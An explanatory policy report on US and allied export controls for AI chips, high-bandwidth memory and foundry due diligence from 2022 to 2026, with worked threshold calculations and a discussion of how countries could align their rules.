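# Aligning export controls on AI chips, high-bandwidth memory and data-centre equipment across countries, with auditing and room for ordinary computing

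## How export controls work and who makes AI hardware

An export control is a law that requires government permission before listed goods, software or technology go to certain places, users or uses. Governments have long applied such controls to arms and "dual-use" goods, which serve both civil and military purposes. Since October 2022 the United States has also applied them to the processors that train and run advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models and to the computers that contain those processors. In December 2024 it added the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that supplies the processors with data. Since November 2026 the rules have also covered some of the computing power that data centres rent out over a network. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the American controls. Other governments have their own controls, which differ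 in what they cover and whom they apply to.

The controls mainly target China. According to BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), advanced chips could help China modernise its armed forces, improve the calculations behind weapons design and run comprehensive surveillance. But the same chips also have many ordinary uses, and American firms are not the only possible suppliers. One member of Congress relayed a constituent's complaint that the 2022 rule was too broad and that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap it left. BIS (2023) replied that it "shares concerns about imposing unilateral controls that create an unlevel playing field".

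Three aims follow from these difficulties. The first is matching controls, which have the same practical effect in each country even where the legal texts differ, so that a buyer refused by one country cannot simply order from another. The second is auditability, which means an outsider should be able to check whether exporters, data centres and licensing authorities follow the rules. The third is freedom for non-frontier use, which covers scientific simulation, small-model training, product recommendation and all other computing that uses the same hardware at a far smaller scale than the most capable AI models.

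### Licences and the movements they cover

A licence is permission for a single transaction or a class of them. Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the BIS rulebook, three kinds of movement can need one. Sending a server from California to Malaysia is an export. If the Malaysian buyer ships it on to China, that is a reexport, which BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport* defines as a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another. If the buyer instead sells it to a second company in Malaysia, that is an in-country transfer, which can need a licence even though the server crosses no border.

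A US-made item stays subject to the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) however many times its owners ship or resell it, according to BIS's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country) of U.S.-origin items*. Goods that pass through one country on the way to another count as an export to the final destination, under the legal definition of export that CustomsMobile reproduces. The definition also covers technology. An engineer in California who releases controlled chip technology to a foreign colleague has made a "deemed export" to the colleague's country of citizenship or permanent residency.

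### What triggers a licence requirement

Most licence requirements depend first on what the item is. BIS keeps a catalogue called the Commerce Control List and gives each entry a code. Entry 3A090 covers the powerful chips used in AI data centres, and includes any chip whose computing power exceeds a set threshold. Goods not on the list, including many ordinary consumer and industrial products, can usually be exported without a licence.

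For most items, the need for a licence depends on the destination as well as the classification code. Chips in entry 3A090 need a licence for China. Since 19 November 2026, they have also needed one for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for qualifying American-owned buyers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS added these five countries because of the risk of diversion, the movement of a lawfully exported item to an unauthorised user, place or use.

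A licence requirement can also depend on who the user is. BIS maintains an Entity List of companies and other organisations that can be supplied only under licence. In October 2023 it added two Chinese developers of advanced computing chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, therefore needs a BIS licence before sending these firms the chips it has made for them.

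Finally, an end-use control applies because of what somebody will do with an item, whatever its destination. The rule of November 2026 contains one, which National Law Review (2026) describes as a worldwide licence requirement for AI chips bound for a data centre that gives companies from certain countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. Chips bound for a data centre in an allied country can therefore need a licence even if they otherwise would not.

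The "certain countries" that recur throughout the American rules are Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo (BIS's Country Group D:5), which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. This report calls them "restricted countries". Many of the rules also apply to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in a restricted country, so being in Singapore does little to exempt a Chinese firm's subsidiary.

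### How BIS decides on an application

A licence requirement only obliges the exporter to apply for a licence. Officials review the application under one of three main licensing policies, and BIS publishes which policy applies to each kind of transaction. Under a presumption of approval, the applicant can expect a licence unless officials find a reason to refuse. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant has to show why officials should grant one. In a case-by-case review, officials judge the application on its facts, with no presumption either way.

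The chip rules use all three kinds of licence review. In October 2023 BIS extended the licence requirement to many countries beyond China. It presumed approval for most of them, but presumed denial for restricted countries and for companies headquartered there. In January 2026 BIS moved chips for China up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 from presumed denial to case-by-case review, with conditions (Federal Register, 2026). For example, the exporter must certify that total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of those to customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips before export.

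Such changes affect whether firms apply for a licence at all. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year from the January 2026 rule, reasoning that firms are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default. Counts of refused licences therefore understate the effect of a presumption of denial, because many would-be exporters never apply.

A licence exception lets exporters carry out some transactions that would otherwise need a licence, without applying for one. The exporter must meet every condition and bears the risk of misjudging whether it has. According to Mondaq (2025), one exception that matters for the hardware trade, Advanced Compute Manufacturing, lets companies move advanced chips for development, production and storage anywhere except the arms-embargoed countries.

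### The foreign direct product rule

All this applies only to items that are subject to American law. Goods that leave a US port clearly are. But a company might design a chip in California, have a foundry make it in Taiwan, and have a packaging plant fit it with Korean memory. If the finished product goes straight from Taiwan to China, it has never been in the United States.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has two ways of controlling foreign-made goods. The *de minimis* test covers a foreign product that contains more than a specified percentage, by value, of controlled American content. This works poorly for AI chips, because much of the American contribution is in the design and the factory's machines, and little is in countable parts. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS claims jurisdiction over goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. The rule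 is a set of rules, each for a different combination of goods, destinations and users. BIS created the one for advanced computing in October 2022 because, as it later explained, manufacturers outside the United States make many of the chips in question with American software, technology or tools.

For the Californian chip, the tests in BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* run as follows:

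1. How did the foundry make it? The chip qualifies if it is the direct product of certain listed US technology or software. It also qualifies if it comes from a plant, or from a "major component" of a plant, that is itself the direct product of such technology or software. A major component is any equipment essential to production, testing equipment included, so one essential machine is enough. Taiwan's leading foundry uses many American machines, and the chip passes.
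2. What is it? It must belong to entry 3A090, to the parallel entry for computers that contain such chips, or to one of a few related entries. A simple chip for a household appliance, made with the same machines, falls outside this particular rule.
3. Where is it going? Until January 2025 this test confined the rule to certain groups of countries and to companies with headquarters in restricted countries. A rule of that month extended it to every destination in the world, and Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the wider scope in November 2026.
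4. Does this shipment need a licence? Passing the first three tests makes the chip subject to the EAR and nothing more. The exporter must still go through item, destination, user and use. A shipment from Taiwan to an ordinary buyer in Japan generally needs no licence, while one to China does.

The Korean memory can also come under the same rule when sold on its own. In December 2024 BIS added certain HBM to entry 3A090, so a Korean producer that uses American tools faces the same tests if it wants to sell such memory directly to China. According to National Law Review, a foreign-made chip that is subject to the EAR remains so after a manufacturer builds it into a foreign-made board or server.

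An application's chances can depend on the shipping route. The case-by-case review of January 2026 applies only to exports from the United States. Under the Federal Register text, the same chip sent directly from Taiwan to China still faces a presumption of denial. A seller who wants the more favourable policy has to bring the chips to the United States first, where they are tested.

### Who makes the hardware

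The example fairly closely matches where the industry is actually located. Several countries contribute to making an AI server, and a few firms dominate most stages of production.

| Stage | What happens | Main countries | Main firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers plan the processor's circuits | United States; China | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Broadcom; Huawei |
| Chipmaking tools | Suppliers build the machines that print, deposit, etch and inspect circuits | Netherlands; Japan; United States | ASML; Tokyo Electron; Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA |
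| Fabrication | Foundries make the chips on silicon wafers | Taiwan; South Korea; China | TSMC; Samsung; SMIC |
| Memory | Producers stack memory chips into HBM | South Korea; United States | SK Hynix, Samsung; Micron |
| Packaging | Plants join processor and HBM in one unit | Taiwan; United States | TSMC, ASE; Amkor |
| Servers | Assemblers mount the units on boards and in racks | Taiwan; United States | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron; Dell, Supermicro |
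| Data centres | Operators install servers and use or rent out their computing power | United States; growing in South-East Asia and the Gulf | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle |

For finished chips, the foreign direct product rule gives Washington a legal claim over nearly all of this chain, since American tools or software are used at almost every stage, but the claim is weaker in practice. If a foreign company breaks the rules, BIS can impose civil penalties or cut it off from American exports. That is a serious threat to TSMC or SK Hynix, which could hardly operate without American supplies, but probably less of one to a small trading company that exists to resell a few racks of servers and can close quickly. Catching such a company depends largely on the authorities of the country where it does business. BIS in effect acknowledges this in its licensing policy for the five countries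 added in November 2026. National Law Review reports that BIS will consider how effective each country's own export controls are and how well that country coordinates with it on enforcement.

Differences between countries' servicing rules also weaken controls on chipmaking tools. China has its own chip designers and foundries, but the foundries are held back largely by limited access to foreign machines. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis of a bill in Congress, reports that American toolmakers may not service advanced equipment in Chinese plants known to produce advanced chips, while the Netherlands and Japan still let ASML and Tokyo Electron do so. These machines need constant calibration and replacement parts. American firms therefore lose the servicing business, while ASML and Tokyo Electron keep their own machines running. The two companies rely mostly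 on locally hired Chinese engineers, and ChinaTalk expects those engineers to carry on the work even if the companies leave. It is much less certain where the plants would then get all their replacement parts.

Chinese companies that could not buy AI chips could apparently rent time on them in Southeast Asia, so the hardware did not need to reach China. As the controls tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand climbed into the top ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* of January 2025 that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over the previous few years. That is roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He said much of it was for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and other Chinese companies.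 His figure is an industry estimate and does not show how many controlled chips the buildings held, but it shows how much can depend on a country that neither designs nor fabricates the leading AI processors.

### The US rules from 2022 to 2026

BIS usually issues its chip controls as interim final rules, which take effect at once or soon after publication while the public comments on them. This lets BIS act quickly, but exporters face frequent revisions. Until January 2025, the controls generally widened. That month, BIS issued both the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme with tiers of countries, and *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which dealt with checks by foundries and packaging firms. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. One of the two 2026 rules eases sales to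 China, while the other restricts what Chinese companies can rent abroad.

| Date | Main change | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | First controls on AI chips, computers containing them and advanced chipmaking tools for China | BIS |
| 17 October 2023 | New chip thresholds; licence requirement extended to many more countries | BIS |
| 2 December 2024 | Controls on HBM; more chipmaking tools and new foreign direct product rules for them | BIS |
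| 13–16 January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, with worldwide licensing; due-diligence rule for foundries and packagers | Mondaq; BIS |
| 15 January 2026 | Case-by-case review for exports of H200-class chips from the United States to China | Federal Register |
| 19 November 2026 | Control on remote access; licences for five more countries; most of the AI Diffusion Rule rescinded | Morrison Foerster |

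## How a controlled AI chip is defined

The AI-chip entry, 3A090, is based mainly on two numbers. Total processing performance (TPP) measures how much arithmetic a chip can do in a second, and performance density measures how much of it the chip can do per square millimetre of silicon. Whether a less powerful chip is controlled also depends on whether its maker designed or marketed it for data centres. Foundries and packaging firms must follow an extra rule, because they often cannot tell what a customer's chip will be able to do.

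### The two formulas

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip can perform each second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third, which is the step that neural networks repeat most. The industry counts this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The inputs come from the manufacturer's own performance claims, as National Law Review notes, so in practice an exporter multiplies the operations per second on the data sheet by the bit length.

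Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. Most AI chips do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so multiplying speed by bit length gives roughly the same score at either precision. Where the scores differ, the highest one counts. The extra speed that manufacturers advertise from skipping zeros ("sparsity") does not count.

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

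A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The applicable area, in square millimetres, includes only logic dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in advanced chips. A maker therefore cannot lower the density by adding cheap older silicon to the package.

The entry has an upper tier, 3A090.a, and a lower one, 3A090.b. A chip belongs to a tier if it meets either of that tier's two tests.

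| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a, first test | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a, second test | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b, first test | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b, second test | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

A note to the entry excludes any chip with a TPP below 4,800 that its maker neither designed nor marketed for data centres. A gaming chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is controlled like any other chip, though it may qualify for a licence exception.

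### Working the numbers

Nvidia's data sheet for the H100, its main AI chip of 2022 and 2023, lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second with sparsity, or 1,979 trillion without. Multiplying the figure without sparsity by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832, more than three times the upper threshold. The die measures 814 square millimetres, so the density is about 19.4. The table shows the same calculations for some other Nvidia products, using published specifications.

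| Chip | Sold for | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Data centres | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| H20 | Data centres | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Outside both tiers |
| L4 | Data centres | about 1,940 | 294 | 6.6 | 3A090.a |
| RTX 4070 Ti | Gaming | about 2,570 | 294 | 8.7 | Outside, as a gaming chip |
| RTX 5090 | Gaming | about 6,700 | 750 | 8.9 | 3A090.a |
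| RTX 5090 D | Gaming | about 4,750 | 750 | 6.3 | Outside, as a gaming chip |

The L4 and the RTX 4070 Ti show how much the words "designed or marketed" matter. Nvidia builds both from the same die, and the gaming card has the higher TPP and density. Yet the L4 is in the upper tier and the gaming card is outside the entry. If Nvidia began to advertise the RTX 4070 Ti for data centres, the card would move into 3A090.a with no change to the hardware.

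The RTX 5090 is too powerful to qualify for the exclusion. Nvidia made a slower version for China, the RTX 5090 D, which scores about 50 points below 4,800. The H20, also made for China, scores 32 points below the threshold in the lower tier's first test.

This calculation doesn't depend on what the buyer does with the chip. TPP is a theoretical peak, which real programs seldom approach, and it counts a weather model's arithmetic the same way as a language model's. AMD's MI300A, the processor in the El Capitan supercomputer, exceeds a TPP of 4,800 on 64-bit arithmetic alone, the kind that scientific simulation uses.

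### From interconnect speed to density

The first version of the entry, in October 2022, used the speed of data transfer between chips as its second measure instead. It covered chips that scored at least 4,800 for arithmetic performance, on much the same scale, and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The second condition was reasonable enough, because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another, and slow connections hold back the whole cluster. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and a transfer rate of exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

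Because a chip had to meet both thresholds to be controlled, Nvidia could avoid the controls by falling below just one. It sold Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with the same computing speed but a transfer rate cut to 400, and then the H800, a similarly modified H100. BIS later wrote that it had learned of chips with "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the controlled ones. The Chinese developer DeepSeek supported this in December 2024, when it reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using special software its engineers had written to make the most of the slower connections.

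In October 2023 BIS dropped the interconnect test. Keeping only the 4,800 threshold would have left another gap, since a data centre could have bought more chips that each scored slightly lower. The new density measure narrows that gap, because a chip that does a lot of arithmetic for its size is probably a building block for AI clusters, whereas a large, slow one is a costly way to get the same computing power. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes a "gray zone" that came with the new measure, in which sellers of less dense chips must notify BIS before exporting and may face licence requirements later.

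The density test also has weaknesses. A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 stays outside both tiers if its die is larger than 750 square millimetres (2,400 ÷ 3.2). The H20 is such a chip. Nvidia made it from the same large die as the H100 and disabled much of the arithmetic circuitry, which still counts towards the area. A chip with a TPP of nearly 4,800 would need about 3,000 square millimetres to stay outside the entry, more than three dies of the largest size that current machines can print, so this method becomes uneconomic as performance rises. A chip with a TPP under 1,600 is outside the entry at any density. Ten chips just under that limit have about the same peak arithmetic performance as one H100, though connecting them adds expense and reduces performance.

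A more serious omission is memory bandwidth. When a language model writes an answer, the processor repeatedly reads the model's parameters from memory, and memory speed often limits it more than arithmetic speed does. The H20 has only 15% of the H100's TPP but faster memory, about 4 terabytes a second against 3.35, so it is much better at running models than its TPP suggests. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia directly that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, but did not change the published thresholds. BIS's January 2026 licensing policy for H200-class chips limits memory bandwidth, but entry 3A090.a still does not.

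### What foundries and packaging firms must presume

Nvidia knows the TPP of its own chips, but a foundry may not know the TPP of a chip it makes for another company. According to BIS, contracts can prohibit a foundry from analysing the customer's design file, and the file may not be enough to determine the TPP anyway. A customer can also take dies that look harmless on their own and have another company package them together into a chip above the threshold.

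In October 2023, BIS began requiring foundries to make enquiries if a product would contain both more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, a combination it treated as a warning sign. BIS then found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the thresholds. In October 2024, the research firm TechInsights reportedly found a die made by TSMC in an AI processor from Huawei, a company that TSMC could not lawfully supply with such chips. Press reports traced the order to a Chinese designer, Sophgo, which denied any business with Huawei.

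In January 2025 BIS therefore reversed the burden of proof. According to Morrison Foerster's summary of the rule, a foundry or packaging firm must presume that an advanced logic chip belongs to 3A090.a and that its maker designed or marketed it for data centres. "Advanced" means made with roughly the 16-nanometre generation of manufacturing process or a later one. BIS preferred this test because a foundry always knows which process it is using, but the presumption also covers many chips that have nothing to do with AI, including most modern phone processors.

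The January 2025 rule offered several ways out. One depended on the designer:

- An approved designer is a company that has applied to BIS and passed a review by a committee of US officials. BIS publishes the names.
- An authorised designer has not yet passed that review but has its headquarters in Taiwan or in Country Groups A:1 or A:5, which include most close US allies, and has no disqualifying link to a restricted country. This status was meant to be temporary.

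The other ways out required the chip to have fewer than 30 billion transistors. Either the foundry, if it packaged the chip itself outside the restricted countries, or a packaging firm on a second BIS list could attest to this. The limit was well above the 19 billion transistors in Apple's A17 Pro phone processor and well below the 80 billion in the H100.

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule of November 2026 removed those attestations for designers from the five countries that it brought under licence and from Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. A designer counts as coming from one of these places if it is based there or if its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. Such a designer generally has to be approved or authorised, however few transistors its chip has. If it is neither, the foundry needs a licence to ship the chip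 to any destination. Foundries have to check the designer's location and its parent's headquarters separately.

In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says it wants oversight of companies from certain countries that use advanced factories in third countries. But the change also affects designers in friendly countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) singles out Israel, which has a large chip-design industry but is in neither Country Group A:1 nor A:5. Israeli companies cannot become authorised designers, so Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for any that BIS has not already approved. This seems unlikely to be a considered judgement about Israel, because when BIS extended the licence requirement for AI chips in 2023, it exempted Country Group A:6, which includes Israel. Israeli buyers could therefore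 import an H100 without a licence, but a foundry may now need one to deliver a modest chip that an Israeli company designed.

*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in South Korea's *Electronic Times*, reports concern that closing the approved-packager route will also hurt Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging firms, which used it to handle orders from third-country designers quickly. According to the article, the United States says it closed the route because Chinese companies were obtaining advanced chips through shell companies abroad.

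Authorised status also has a time limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the cut-off from 13 April to 31 December 2026. After that date, a designer that applies for approval gets authorised status for only 180 days. BIS expected about 20 more designers to be approved as a result of the extension. Unless BIS moves the date again, even designers in allied countries will soon need its approval to use an advanced foundry without a licence.

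### Could other countries copy the definition?

TPP and density would be fairly easy for other countries to copy. A customs officer can work out TPP from a data sheet, and a laboratory can measure a die. The phrase "designed or marketed for data centres" is harder, since two authorities could disagree about the same brochure. The foundry rules would be hardest, because a second country would need to review designers itself or accept the American list.

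Complexity is a further obstacle. One company told BIS that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the 2022 rule, and that other firms would either break it unknowingly or refuse lawful business to be safe. BIS disagreed but simplified the calculation in 2023. A licensing office with few engineers would presumably find the full American text difficult, especially the notes.

Other governments mostly start from a different measure, "adjusted peak performance" (APP). The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agrees common lists of arms and dual-use goods, uses APP to control computers. The European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea build their lists on Wassenaar's, and Taiwan models its own on the EU's. The United States keeps the Wassenaar entry alongside 3A090.

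| Jurisdiction | List | Main performance measure | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Commerce Control List, 3A090 | TPP and density of a chip | 4,800, or 1,600 with density of 5.92; lower tier below that |
| European Union | Annex I to the Dual-Use Regulation | APP of a computer; further advanced-computing items since 2025 | APP above 70 |
| United Kingdom | Strategic export control lists | APP of a computer | Wassenaar level |
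| Japan | Export Trade Control Order | APP of a computer | Wassenaar level |
| South Korea | Public notice on strategic items | APP of a computer | Wassenaar level |
| Taiwan | Strategic high-tech commodities list | APP of a computer, following the EU | Wassenaar level |

APP counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more, in trillions of operations a second, and multiplies it by 0.9 or 0.3 depending on the type of processor. This suited the supercomputers of the 2000s, which ran physical simulations, but it suits AI badly because developers train models with 16-bit and 8-bit numbers. A server with eight H100s scores about 80 even at the lower weight and is therefore controlled. A server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300s scores 9 at most, because Nvidia gave up nearly all the chip's 64-bit performance to make room for AI arithmetic. The B300 server therefore needs no licence under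 the Wassenaar entry, although it is more than three times as powerful as the H100 server when measured by TPP.

So the shared entry cannot replace 3A090, and it will become less useful as chipmakers specialise. The European Commission's 2025 revision of Annex I added some advanced-computing circuits and assemblies, although it is less clear how closely those entries resemble the American ones. National additions like these change often, so exporters have to check each country's current text. For now, the foreign direct product rule covers much of the difference between the lists.

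### Who would update a shared threshold

The 4,800 threshold dates from 2022 and roughly matches the performance of a chip that Nvidia launched in 2020. By National Law Review's estimates, the B200's TPP is 36,000 and the B300's is 54,000, which is more than eleven times the threshold. The best gaming cards also exceed 4,800, so a fixed threshold gradually covers more consumer products. Raising it would free those cards from controls, but also data-centre chips that are still useful in bulk. Whoever maintained a common definition would have to decide every few years whether to raise the threshold.

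BIS can set the threshold quickly with an interim final rule, after consulting technical advisory committees that include American industry. The Wassenaar Arrangement works by consensus and Russia is a member, so it is unlikely to agree on a threshold aimed at China and Russia. Allied governments could instead adopt the American threshold in their own laws, including any later changes BIS makes. That would keep the numbers identical, but few parliaments would be happy to let a foreign agency rewrite their export law, particularly one that has revised its chip rules almost every year.

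A timetable agreed in advance might be easier to accept. The foundry rule already has one for chips without high-bandwidth memory, whose 30-billion-transistor limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. Supplier countries could schedule increases in the TPP threshold the same way and meet only when a new design made the schedule obsolete. The countries would still need to change their rules on the same day. BIS defended the speed of its 2022 rule by arguing that six months' notice would have let Chinese buyers stockpile, and a country that adopted a tighter threshold six months after the others would give those buyers the same opportunity.

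## How high-bandwidth memory is controlled

The formula for total processing performance (TPP) leaves out memory, although slow memory leaves an AI chip idle much of the time. Since December 2024 BIS has controlled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) under its own heading in the AI-chip entry, 3A090.c. Three companies make nearly all of it, so HBM should be easier to control than most parts of an AI server. The main weakness is that once a manufacturer packages the memory with a processor, BIS judges the product by the processor alone.

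### What the memory does

An HBM stack consists of ordinary memory dies connected by tiny vertical wires that run through the silicon. A packaging plant mounts the stack beside the processor, usually on a shared slice of silicon called an interposer, so they can exchange data over a thousand or more parallel connections. Grunewald and Akula (2026), in *High-Bandwidth Memory*, estimate that HBM makes up half the production cost of an AI chip.

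CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* (2026) explains that HBM holds the model's parameters, its intermediate results and the stored context of each conversation. The processor has to read these before it can calculate anything. Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each runs on a single Nvidia H100. To produce each word or part of a word, the chip reads all 70 gigabytes, which takes about 21 milliseconds at 3.35 terabytes a second. The arithmetic, about 140 billion operations, takes about 0.07 milliseconds at the chip's peak 8-bit speed. Doubling the chip's TPP would therefore hardly make it any faster. The H20 has a much lower TPP but faster memory, and would take about a sixth less time.

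Operators recover much of the lost time by serving many users at once, because the chip can then read the parameters once for all of them. With a few hundred requests at a time, arithmetic becomes the limit again, although the chip still has to read each conversation's context separately. Training uses large batches, so arithmetic limits it more often. BIS still considers HBM critical to both training and serving, because a faster processor needs faster and larger memory to reach its full performance.

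### The definition

Memory bandwidth density = bandwidth ÷ area of the package or stack

Export control entry 3A090.c covers high-bandwidth memory (HBM) with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. BIS chose density because chip designers could have avoided a limit on bandwidth alone by using more, smaller stacks at little extra cost. Every HBM stack in production in December 2024 exceeded the threshold.

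HBM3E, the type of memory in Nvidia's H200, has 1,024 data connections per stack, each with a published speed of about 9.2 gigabits a second. A stack can therefore transfer about 1,178 gigabytes a second (1,024 × 9.2 ÷ 8). If it measures 11 by 11 millimetres, its bandwidth density is about 9.7 gigabytes a second per square millimetre (1,178 ÷ 121), nearly five times the threshold. The table gives the same calculation for other memory, using typical published speeds and approximate sizes.

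| Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Area (mm²) | Density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDDR6, for graphics cards | 64 | 168 | 0.4 | Outside 3A090.c |
| HBM2 | 256 | 92 | 2.8 | Controlled, but a licence exception may apply |
| HBM2E | 460 | 110 | 4.2 | Controlled |
| HBM3 | 819 | 121 | 6.8 | Controlled |
| HBM3E | 1,178 | 121 | 9.7 | Controlled |

The definition applies whether or not the memory follows the official HBM standards of JEDEC, the industry's standards body. *JEDEC releases new SPHBM4 standard to slash AI memory costs* (Shilov, 2026) describes a cheaper design that is meant to match the bandwidth of HBM4, the newest generation, without a silicon interposer. A definition based on interposers would not have covered this design. At HBM4's roughly 2,000 gigabytes a second, the new memory would need a package of about 1,000 square millimetres, eight times the area of an HBM3E stack,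 to fall below the density threshold.

### Licences and the exception for older memory

An HBM stack needs a licence if it is going to a restricted country, or to a company anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one. BIS presumes denial in most cases, but it presumes approval for plants in restricted countries that belong to companies from elsewhere. These requirements cover fewer countries than those for AI chips. Under the 2024 rule, an exporter could send loose HBM to an ordinary buyer in the United Arab Emirates without a licence, but needed one to send an H100.

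Licence Exception HBM covers memory with a density below 3.3, in practice little beyond HBM2. The exporter must have its headquarters in the United States or a close ally, sell directly to the company that designed the finished chip, and ship straight to the packaging plant. The finished chips must generally fall below the AI-chip thresholds too. If the plant belongs to an American or allied company, it confirms in writing that it packaged the memory and sent it on to the designer. Any other plant must return the finished chips to the exporter, which checks that they contain as many stacks as it sent. If the numbers differ by more than 1%, the exporter must find out why before going any further. If it cannot, it must report to BIS within 60 days.

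BIS expected only about ten such reports a year, but the exception is one of the few parts of the chip rules with a built-in audit, because an inspector could compare the two counts.

### Memory inside a package

BIS excludes a package that combines HBM with a processor from 3A090.c if its "dominant function" is processing. If the logic only controls the memory and passes data in and out, the package still counts as memory. For packages that are excluded, TPP and performance density determine whether the product is controlled as an AI chip. If the processor doesn't meet the thresholds for either tier, the whole product is outside 3A090, regardless of its memory.

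BIS was concerned about HBM sold on its own, and reasoned that the controls on the finished product were enough. It also noted that some consumer electronics contain HBM. The reasoning works for an H100, which needs a licence for China because of its processor, but not for a product whose memory is worth more than its processor. The packaging rule measures only the processor, but ZDNet Korea reported in January 2026 that Washington sees AI computing power as a property of the whole system, including the processor, the memory and the connections between chips.

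The rules are inconsistent because an exporter who uses the licence exception for HBM2 must record every stack, while an exporter who ships HBM3E inside a low-performance product does not have to count stacks. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole to bring banned HBM* and other outlets relayed a report by The Information that traders had diverted HBM to China inside such products. The coverage gives no total, so the scale is unknown.

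BIS could redraft the definition in several ways, each of which would affect some legitimate products.

| Redraft | Legitimate products it would catch | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Control every product that contains HBM above the density threshold | Network routers, programmable chips, scientific processors, some older gaming cards | Most of these have little to do with AI |
| Control products with a lot of memory bandwidth for their TPP | Memory-expansion units, some network chips and scientific processors | BIS would have to choose and update another threshold |
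| Control products from which someone could recover working memory | Prototypes, development boards, modular designs | Officials would have to examine how each product is built |
| Make packaging firms account for every stack | None directly, though small chip designers would face more paperwork | The check is only as good as the firms' records |

Gaming cards are on the list because the first product to use HBM, in 2015, was an AMD graphics chip for gamers. Tom's Hardware's *Penguin shows off photonic memory box at SC26* describes a more current example, a unit that adds up to 576 gigabytes of HBM3E to existing computers over optical links. The unit contains about as much HBM as four H200s but does very little arithmetic, so it would fail almost any test that compares memory with processing. It may already count as memory under the current note, because its logic mainly controls and connects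 the stacks. A chip like the H20 would also stand out, because it has about eight times as much bandwidth per unit of TPP as the H100.

The bandwidth-to-TPP test looks like the best of these, provided BIS applied it only to restricted countries and to companies headquartered there, as it does with loose HBM. A router maker could then sell to Germany as before and would need a licence only for China. Exporters could work out the ratio from a data sheet, and a designer who added processing power to lower it would bring the product closer to the TPP thresholds. Packaging firms could keep stack counts as a second check. Grunewald and Akula propose a lighter measure: BIS would issue "red flag" warnings about orders that make the memory easy to recover. BIS could do that quickly, but a warning works only if the seller is willing to turn down business.

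### Why South Korea matters most

Samsung and SK hynix hold more than 80% of the HBM market, according to *한국산 HBM 빼돌리는 중국 업자 "이건 애국"…수법은?*, a November 2026 report by the Korean broadcaster SBS. Together with the American company Micron, they account for 97% of HBM wafer production, according to Grunewald and Akula. Estimates for mid-2025 generally put SK hynix at around 60% of shipments and Samsung and Micron at about a fifth each, though which of those two ranks second varies with the quarter and the measure.

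South Korea's law is much stricter about the knowledge needed to make memory than about the finished product. The government designates some processes as "national core technology", and leaking them abroad is a crime. In September 2026, Korea JoongAng Daily's *China linked to three quarters of Korea's chip tech leaks* reported on 24 semiconductor cases over 20 years, 18 of them linked to China. Of the 90 defendants, 44 went to prison, for an average of about two years and seven months, and 44 received suspended sentences. The longest term was seven years, for a former Samsung employee accused of leaking memory technology for use by ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's main maker of this kind of memory.

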